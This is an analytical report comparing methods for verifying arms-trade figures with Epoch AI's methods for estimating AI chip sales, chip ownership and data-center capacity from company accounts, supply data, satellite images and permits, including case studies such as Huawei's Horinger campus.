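For decades, the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the US State Department each published estimates of the world arms trade. The CRS reported on arms transfers to developing countries, while the State Department's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* (WMEAT) covered every country.

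The CRS series includes the ammunition and services that SIPRI leaves out, and gives figures for governments that publish none. For example, *Conventional Arms Transfers to Developing Nations, 2008-2015* (Theohary 2016) estimates that China signed $6 billion in arms agreements with developing countries in 2015. But the series excludes all supplies to rebel groups. It counts weapons by supplier and region, so it is of little help in checking a declared sale to a particular country.

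Outsiders cannot audit the Congressional Research Service's (CRS) estimates. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2016), the CRS had access to government databases that were unclassified but unpublished. Perlo Freeman suspects that some of the information came from US intelligence. If so, the CRS may have known about deals that the press never reported, but readers cannot tell which of its figures draw on that intelligence.

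Some CRS figures look wrong. The CRS put Italy's arms deliveries in 2015 at $1.8 billion, while the EU's annual report, using Italy's own data, gave $3.6 billion. The Italian figure is more believable because a government has little reason to report double its actual arms exports. Checking Italy's declaration against the CRS figure would have cast doubt on the number that was probably closer to the truth.

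WMEAT, by contrast, overcounted American exports. Perlo-Freeman found that it estimated American companies' direct sales from their export licences, assuming that the companies would deliver everything over the four years for which a licence is normally valid. A licence for $400 million of equipment would then add $100 million a year to American exports, even if the company shipped only half of it or sent it to an American base in Japan. WMEAT's figure for the world arms trade in 2015 was $192 billion, more than four times the CRS figure of $46.2 billion.

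The CRS left out these direct sales because the official data on them were poor. The State Department's figures for deliveries were above $30 billion in some years and below $1 billion in others, and actual exports cannot have varied that much. The figures for the highest years seem to have included deliveries to American forces abroad.

In December 2021, Congress repealed the law that required WMEAT, according to Justia's *22 U.S.C. § 2593b* (2021), and the State Department published the last edition in August 2022. Responsible Statecraft's *Where are our weapons going?* (2022) reported that the reasons were unclear. Cohen and Allen were less concerned, because they thought WMEAT mostly summarized data that people could get elsewhere. That is a fair description of its figures for American exports, but it is less true of China and Belarus, which published no figures on their arms exports.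 For those two countries, Perlo Freeman could only use the American series and the commercial publisher IHS Jane's, none of which relied only on open sources. The CRS series appears to have ended with its December 2016 edition.

IHS Jane's offers an alternative to the government series, but it charges for its data and does not fully explain its method. It estimated world arms deliveries at $62.3 billion in 2016.

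### Tracing weapons found in war zones

The compilations above depend on someone having recorded a transfer. Field investigators start from the weapon instead. They photograph the serial numbers and factory marks on weapons that soldiers or police have recovered, and the batch numbers on ammunition boxes. Then they ask the manufacturer and the exporting government who bought the item. If the buyer passed it on, they ask the next owner, and so on until someone has no record or refuses to answer. This often shows roughly where the weapon left lawful possession, known as the point of diversion.

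Conflict Armament Research, a British organization founded in 2011, sends teams to do this work, and so do the UN panels of experts that monitor arms embargoes. In *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), Conflict Armament Research drew on more than 40,000 items that its teams had documented in Iraq and Syria over about three years. One was an anti-tank missile that a manufacturer in the European Union had sold to the United States, which supplied it to a group fighting in Syria. Islamic State forces in Iraq obtained it within two months of its leaving the factory. An accurate export return would have shown only the sale to the United States.

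Field teams can also trace components, most of which SIPRI excludes. In January 2024 Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv, Ukraine. It found more than 290 foreign electronic components, about three-quarters of them from companies incorporated in the United States. SIPRI's database can record the missile as a transfer from North Korea to Russia, but it can't record the chips inside.

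Outsiders can check part of this evidence. Photographs of serial numbers are hard to dispute, and another investigator can ask the manufacturer the same questions. But companies and governments don't have to reply, and their replies are often confidential. The work also depends on grants and on access to the front line, so coverage varies from war to war.

Traced weapons are not a random sample either, because they come from places that investigators could reach and from the forces that lost ground there. If half of the rifles in one captured store came from a single country, that country may have supplied more or less than half of the army's rifles. Field tracing therefore cannot give a total for the illegal arms trade. It is much better at testing whether a particular weapon reached its declared user, as with the Ukrainian arms that were supposed to go to Kenya but ended up in South Sudan.

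## Counting AI chips from company accounts and production data

Researchers who count AI chips mostly start from company revenue and chip prices, whereas SIPRI starts from reports of individual arms deals and avoids prices. Chip companies seldom say how many chips they have sold, but they do report their revenue, so an outsider who knows a chip's approximate price can estimate the number sold. The most detailed public counts come from Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. It publishes datasets on chip sales, on who owns the chips and on the components that go into them, along with the code and assumptions behind many of its estimates.

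### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company and reports its results every quarter. Its accounts separate data center revenue from gaming and other business, then divide it into "compute" (mainly chips and servers) and networking. In the year to January 2025, data center revenue was $115.3 billion, including $102.3 billion for compute. For each quarter and each chip model, Epoch AI calculates:

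number of chips = compute revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ average price per chip

The accounts supply the first figure. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down sales by model, so the second comes mostly from what its executives tell investors. Prices are harder to establish because large customers negotiate them privately.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia reported $11 billion in revenue from Blackwell, its new generation of chips, about a third of its data center revenue. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI used a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and analysts' estimates of $2.6 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 chips. A rack includes networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, so the price per chip had to be lower than the higher estimates implied. Epoch AI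 settled on $33,000 to $42,000.

Dividing $11 billion by those two prices gives 333,000 and 262,000 chips, with a geometric mean of about 295,000. Roughly two-thirds of Nvidia's fiscal quarter fell in the last three months of 2024, so about 197,000 of the chips would belong to that calendar quarter. The full model's estimate is 201,000, according to Epoch AI's January 2026 table.

The full model draws a price, a revenue share and other uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval is the range that holds the middle 90% of results.

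### Testing the model against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Huang gave investors a rare chance to check such estimates. He said that by October Nvidia had shipped four million chips of the previous generation, Hopper, and six million Blackwells, excluding China. Huang counted each of the two pieces of silicon inside a Blackwell as a separate GPU, so the six million amounts to three million Blackwell chips. Comparing his figure directly with an outside estimate of whole chips would have shown a large discrepancy caused only by the difference in definition.

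Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers for the same period, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15 per cent too low. This is fairly accurate for an estimate from revenue, but the Hopper result is weaker evidence because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure, which brought the model closer to his figure. The documentation mentions no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15 per cent error is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

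Both sides of the comparison also rely on Nvidia, which reported the revenue and the number of chips. They are therefore not fully independent, just as two arms transfer sources are not when one ministry supplies both, although the prices came partly from outside the company. To overstate its chip count by a million without making the average price look wrong, Nvidia would also have had to overstate its revenue by about $25 billion.

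### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Until 2026, Google kept all its TPUs and rented them out, so it had no TPU sales to report. But it buys them through Broadcom, a listed company that helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in its 2024 financial year and said that custom AI chips usually made up 65 to 70 per cent of this revenue, which implies $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending $987 million with Broadcom. That leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion from Google.

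Google doesn't publish the price per chip either, so Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit. A TPU v6e costs an estimated $1,600 to $1,900 to produce. If about 60 per cent of the selling price is profit, Google pays around $4,100. Such estimates can differ a lot. Epoch AI puts the price of the newer TPU v7 at $12,000, while one research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50 per cent more chips for the same money. Epoch AI's estimate of the mix of models relies heavily on private conversations with experts, which readers cannot check.

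Amazon's Trainium chips are even harder to count, because there is little public information on what Amazon pays for them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the first version of Epoch AI's method, based its estimate on two data centers that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. The paper estimated that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of two to three million.

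In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million chips. The estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, which was well outside the estimated range. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites had about one million chips at the end of 2025, about 70 per cent of the total, so both the count and the assumed share were wrong.

The bank Morgan Stanley had already made a better estimate, based on how much packaging capacity TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had set aside for Trainium2. It forecast production of 1.1 to 1.4 million chips in 2025. You et al. cited the forecast but thought it too low. Epoch AI's current figure for 2025 is 1.1 million.

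Epoch AI has since adopted Amazon's total, which makes its dataset more accurate but means it can't be used to check that total. Similarly, a SIPRI entry copied from a government's return can't be used to check the return.

### What an H100-equivalent measures

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents (H100e) with this formula:

H100e per chip = peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

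The divisor is the H100's peak speed. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Some chips reach a higher advertised speed by skipping zeros. Google's TPU v7 can do about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ dense 8-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 2.3 H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

The conversion changes the picture considerably, as the estimates for Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2024 show.

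| Chip | Number shipped | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 681,000 | 1 | 681,000 |
| H20 (slower version for China) | 325,000 | 0.15 | 49,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 201,000 | about 2.5 | about 500,000 |

H100-equivalents put different AI chips on a common scale, as SIPRI's TIV does for weapons. They are much easier to check, because anyone with a specification sheet can recalculate a chip's rating, while outsiders cannot recalculate a fighter's TIV. But the rating covers only one property of the chip, whereas SIPRI compares weapons on several.

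The most important omission from the H100e measure is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. A chip generating text often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, so both are rated at about 0.5 H100e, or half the arithmetic speed of an H100. But the 950DT can move 4 terabytes per second, roughly as much as an H100, while the 950PR can move only 1.6, according to Epoch AI's report on Huawei. A country with a million 950DTs could therefore run models much faster than one with a million 950PRs, though both would count as about 500,000 H100e.

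The measure also leaves out networking. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so 10,000 chips on a fast shared network are more useful for training than 10,000 in scattered servers.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index that covers memory and chip-to-chip communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit written only in H100 equivalents (H100e) could therefore miss much of the growth in what the hardware can do.

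### How many there are

Epoch AI estimates that the six chip designers it covers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon) had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million that year. It has found that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate held throughout 2026, the six would add about 25 million H100e that year, bringing the total to about 45 million. Google's TPUs alone added two million in the third quarter.

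Epoch AI says that most of the 90% intervals for individual chips and quarters extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Nvidia's are often narrower. For example, the interval for the 681,000 Hoppers in the table runs from 580,000 to 797,000. Some intervals don't come from a full model. A note in the data on Huawei's chips describes their intervals as "relatively unprincipled" and warns against taking them "too literally."

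The figures cover chips that the designers have delivered, whether or not anyone has switched them on. They leave out unsold stock, which can be large. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. The figures include chips that have since failed or gone out of use, though probably few, because most of the chips were delivered recently.

Epoch AI thinks the dataset covers over 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with the rest coming from other chips, such as those of Meta, Microsoft, Intel and Cerebras. The estimate rests partly on the argument that people in the industry would have heard of any other maker as large as AMD. This is reasonable for companies looking for customers, but much less so for a government making chips in secret for its own use.

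### Who owns them, and a double count

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the total among the companies that own the chips. Through 2025, Google owned all of its TPUs and Amazon owned all of its Trainiums, so those chips are assigned to them directly. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. For 2025, it estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for about 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for about 9 per cent each.

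Some owners reveal more. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, disclosed before its stock market listing that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. It later reported only megawatts, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the reported capacity and the power each type of chip needs. By that estimate, CoreWeave had the equivalent of about 852,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000.

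Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most. The owner is often not the user, as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Ownership figures also do not show whether an American company's chips are in the United States, Europe or Asia, so they cannot be compared directly with the chips a state declares on its own territory. Researchers need customs records or evidence about individual data centers to make that comparison.

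In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake in the ownership data. It had listed Oracle's Nvidia chips under Oracle but had not properly subtracted them from "Other", the category for owners it does not name. According to Epoch AI's changelog, this inflated the total by around one million H100e, or 5 per cent. The sales dataset had the correct total, so comparing it with the sum of all owners' chips would have exposed the error.

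The 5 per cent overcount is small compared with the usual uncertainty, but it amounts to a million H100e, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet. An error of that size could do real damage in a dispute over a state's declaration. The changelog did give the date, cause and size of the change, whereas SIPRI's database records none of these when SIPRI revises an entry.

### Wafers, packaging and memory as a cross-check

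An AI chip combines one or more processors, cut from a silicon wafer, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC joins these parts for virtually all high-end AI chips, in a process called advanced packaging. Few companies can supply the processors, the memory or the packaging, so their output limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists checking the sales estimates as one of the dataset's purposes.

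The check turns a number of chips into the materials needed to make them. For packaging, the calculation is:

packaging wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

Epoch AI then compares the result with the total supply, which it estimates from TSMC's revenue, memory makers' disclosures and industry reports. In 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 87 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity and 90 per cent of the world's HBM by value, but only 10 per cent of advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory supply therefore constrain the estimates far more tightly than wafer supply does.

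Nvidia used an estimated 58.5 per cent of the packaging capacity. Making twice as many chips would have required more capacity than existed, so the estimate of its chip production cannot be too low by a factor of two unless the supply figures are also badly wrong. This check is much weaker for smaller makers. Amazon used about 6 per cent of the HBM, and the original overestimate of Trainium2 production would have added only about five percentage points, which the remaining supply could have covered.

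Analysts' estimates of packaging are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated Nvidia's use in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For 2025, it estimated 96,000 wafers for Broadcom, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs. JP Morgan's method isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the two sets of estimates rely on the same industry reports.

Unexplained supply can also be a sign of stockpiling. In the last quarter of 2024, 36 per cent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, was not accounted for by the four American designers. The United States was about to restrict sales of this memory to China, and Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to China in December alone. Epoch AI calculated that these were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7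 billion. The unexplained share fell to 15 per cent in the next quarter, after the restrictions began.

The accounts of companies outside China contained signs of a Chinese build-up that no buyer had declared. The gap alone would not have proved it, because the gap also includes unused supply, smaller chip designers and errors in the model.

### Why Chinese chips are harder to count

The revenue method works best for companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom, which sell shares in the United States and face lawsuits or prosecution if they mislead investors. Their customers and suppliers also publish accounts, so a large false figure would be hard to reconcile with theirs. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is not listed on a stock exchange and does not publish its chip sales, so Epoch AI has to choose among others' estimates. For 2025 it considered figures from SemiAnalysis, the research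 firm Bernstein, Bloomberg and the US Commerce Department.

| Estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

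Epoch AI gave most weight to SemiAnalysis because its work was far more detailed. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei was still using foreign memory and processors from TSMC. Epoch AI converts its figure to 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow because it excludes a serious estimate that Epoch AI itself cites. Bernstein's figures come to about 390,000 at the same conversion rates.

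Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are far easier to count because the company is listed in Shanghai. In its annual report, Cambricon reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for other devices, leaving about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. This count is firmer than any that Nvidia's accounts allow, but published figures for the chip's speed vary. Epoch AI rates it at 0.26 H100e, so Cambricon's sales for the year were only about 29,000 H100e.

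Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the supply of memory. Its estimate includes 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 using mostly stockpiled HBM, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM. The total is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e, against 23 million H100e for Nvidia. These figures cannot be added to the totals above because they use a different version of the H100e, which gives credit for fast 4-bit arithmetic and rates Nvidia's B300 at about 3.4 instead of 2.5. This hardly affects the comparison between the two companies, because even if Nvidia's total were a third lower, Huawei's would be less than 6 per cent of it.

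The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Epoch AI cites this to support its estimate, but the two are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 chips with slower memory from a press report of Huawei's plans.

The memory limit should become more useful once Huawei has used up its stockpile, which Epoch AI expects to happen in 2026. Huawei will then depend mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and on smuggling. But the figures for CXMT's output are also estimates. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. If the real figure is 60,000, Huawei could make about twice as many chips with Chinese HBM as the model predicts.

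## Measuring data centers from satellite images and permits

Satellite images and permits can help locate and measure the buildings that house AI chips, whereas sales and ownership figures do not show where the chips are. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has used both images and permits in a database of large AI data centers. It estimates each site's IT power from equipment visible outside the buildings, compares the result with permits and company statements, and works out how many chips that much power could run.

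### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of a new site from the news. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers go through company announcements, press reports, social media and commercial databases. These sources often name only a city or county, so the researchers search the area in Google Earth or in images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Sentinel-2's pictures are free and frequent, but each pixel covers ten metres of ground, so the pictures show little more than cleared land and large roofs.

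For example, the researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. In satellite images of Madison County, they found a large, freshly cleared site with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

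From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so the researchers look for a combination of three features. Cooling units appear as boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows alongside it. The third feature is a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States this is usually a grey slab covered with metal equipment and cables, but in China it is often inside its own building.

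Permits add details that images cannot show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the documents online. These give the number of generators and the capacity of each, and often the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Generator capacity is a rough guide to how much power a site can use, but at the largest sites it is increasingly well below the site's peak power use. Permits describe plans, which may change, while a recent image shows what the builders have installed.

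### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center can't run more chips than it can cool. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

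total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), or about 30 MW per tower. A permit states the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By a standard industry conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 MW, which is within 1 per cent of the model's figure.

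This is an impressive result from counting and measuring fans, but it tests only the first step, because the permit gives the capacity of the cooling towers rather than the computers. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between about 175 and 210 MW. It could be lower if Google installed spare towers.

### From megawatts to chips

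To get from power to a number of chips, Epoch AI calculates:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For servers that do not use Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. At that factor, a building with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rating in H100-equivalents (H100e) gives the site's computing capacity.

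If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI can instead estimate the power from the chips. It trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies rarely disclose the number. Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from the data center's owner and date, using its data on who owns which chips. It assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of two generations of TPU.

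This step is much less independent than counting fans because it relies on the chip sales and ownership estimates that a data center count might otherwise help to test. Some of the ownership estimates for xAI and Amazon came from studying their data centers. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the ownership data that do not depend on its data center estimates.

### How accurate the estimates are

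Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it found the true cooling capacity. Where it had a different figure for comparison, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77 to 118 per cent of that figure.

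Those results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it to fit the same reference cases. Their more cautious estimate is that IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. If Epoch AI estimated 100 MW, the true value would probably be between 71 and 140 MW.

Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power of each building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The evidence included the cooling equipment and a report from Crusoe, the site's developer, that discussed both the site's power capacity and its number of GPUs. The six sources may not all be independent, because a stated capacity and an estimate based on a stated number of chips could both come from Crusoe, whereas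 anyone can photograph the cooling units.

The largest error that Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. The researchers used their model for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, but later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They could tell that something was wrong because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. They might not have noticed an estimate that was only 50 per cent too high.

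### Comparing images with what companies announce

Images are more reliable evidence of whether something visible exists than of how much computing goes on inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide for analysts, gives two examples. (Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so it is not an outside review of it.)

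In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and said it would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But a satellite image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame still looked incomplete in late August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had also changed its schedule by then and expected to finish the first phase in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

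The other example is the Colossus data center that xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The permits available to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines. It received approval for 15 permanent ones by July, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

In Memphis, an independent count of turbines exposed a discrepancy, and the company then changed what it was doing. SIPRI's comparisons with the UN Register include no such result. The turbines were easier to check because they stood in the open and the permit gave an exact number.

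The guide also shows how imprecise power estimates can be. Epoch AI's method gave 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, against a published figure of 300 MW. The substations were better evidence. The local utility had labelled one of them as 150 MW on a satellite image, and another looked about the same size, suggesting that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's announcements supported this.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to determine the number, type or power consumption of chips from them. Epoch AI has answered part of this objection by showing that cooling equipment gives a useful estimate of power capacity. The type of chip is still hard to determine from images.

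Cost is a smaller obstacle. Analysts need a resolution of about 50 centimetres to identify most equipment and 30 centimetres or better to count the fans on some cooling units. According to the Federation of American Scientists, recent images this sharp cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and clouds can delay them. A government could easily afford images of a few hundred sites, but the cost is a burden for a small research group.

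### What the database covers and misses

When the database opened, it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). In July 2026 it covered more than 60 sites and roughly 27 per cent of capacity (Liang, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, 2026). By September it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

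Epoch AI estimates coverage by comparing the capacity at its sites with the world total from its chip sales data, so errors in either figure affect the result. The world average is also a poor guide to coverage in any one country, because most of the sites are in the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites elsewhere to make the coverage more balanced. If another government declared its computing capacity, the database might contain much less than 46 per cent of it.

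Some of the gaps exist because Epoch AI chose to concentrate on the largest sites and leave out most of those that opened before 2024. Many data centers under 100 MW are therefore missing, and together they could hold a lot of computing capacity. Small ones are also harder to find because they attract less news coverage and may occupy part of an existing office or industrial building.

Other gaps come from the method. The cooling model cannot measure Amazon's standard data center, even when Epoch AI knows where it is, because the building has no obvious cooling fans outside. Such a building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, so the gap is important for now. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

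Images also do not show who uses a data center. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, often keep secret which sites they use and how much of each. Not knowing the users would be a serious problem for an agreement that limited the chips a particular AI company could use, but it would not prevent a comparison with a state's declaration of the chips on its territory.

### Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia

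Local governments publish much more in some countries than in others, and permits may not be available outside the United States. Without a permit for Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI based its estimate on seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings that differ mainly in their cooling. In the North zone, one building had three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no visible cooling equipment. AI servers tend to need more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so the researchers concluded from the sparse cooling that this zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and they left it out. In the other two zones,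 they found four buildings that looked finished and had dense cooling, with a total IT power capacity of 286 MW.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a dated history of the site. The last two rows below are forecasts.

| Date | Evidence for the newest building | AI buildings running | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Finished, with fans turning | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
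| May 2026 | Finished, with fans turning and cars parked outside | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Finished, with fans turning | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |
| December 2026 | Local government announced a completion filing in September | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 H100e |
| February 2028 | Under construction in August 2026 | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 H100e |

The researchers could tell that fans were turning because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves coloured "ghosts" in the image. Another image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to tracking activity at a data center once it is built. That seems too pessimistic for sites with exposed fans, although a turning fan does not show how hard the chips are working. Heat-sensing satellites may help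 with this. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish areas as small as 3.5 metres across.

Epoch AI got its figure of 170 MW for the three running buildings by multiplying the cooling model's estimate by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger district. The same adjustment lowers the power it expects from all four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW. The adjustment is sensible, but it comes from a report about the district, not from the images. If Huawei had filled its racks, the estimate for the three buildings would be about 224 MW.

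The number of chips is even less certain. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The building planned for 2028 shows how much estimates of computing capacity depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI expects it to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT, and to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e. That is about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 480 for the three buildings already running. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong Huawei chip could therefore misestimate the computing capacity by more than 70 per cent.

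Cottier and Bye checked the estimate for Horinger against Huawei's total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of them, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. The check could have exposed an absurd estimate, such as one that needed more chips than Huawei had made, but it is otherwise weak because the same sales data helped to produce the estimate.

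Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its estimated range. Epoch AI searched China's main data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but the search could have missed a larger one.

### Counts based on announcements

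Epoch AI also maintains an older dataset of GPU clusters, which relies mainly on public statements. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025) built it from company announcements, web searches and the Top500, a list of supercomputers whose owners submit their own results. They collected data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and estimated that these had 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

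Satellite images have improved considerably on the older dataset because they cover more capacity and depend less on what owners disclose. The older dataset is likely to miss an owner who says nothing. For instance, it includes few of Google's TPUs because Google hardly publicized where it used them. If an owner does announce a system, the dataset mostly repeats the announcement and cannot check it.

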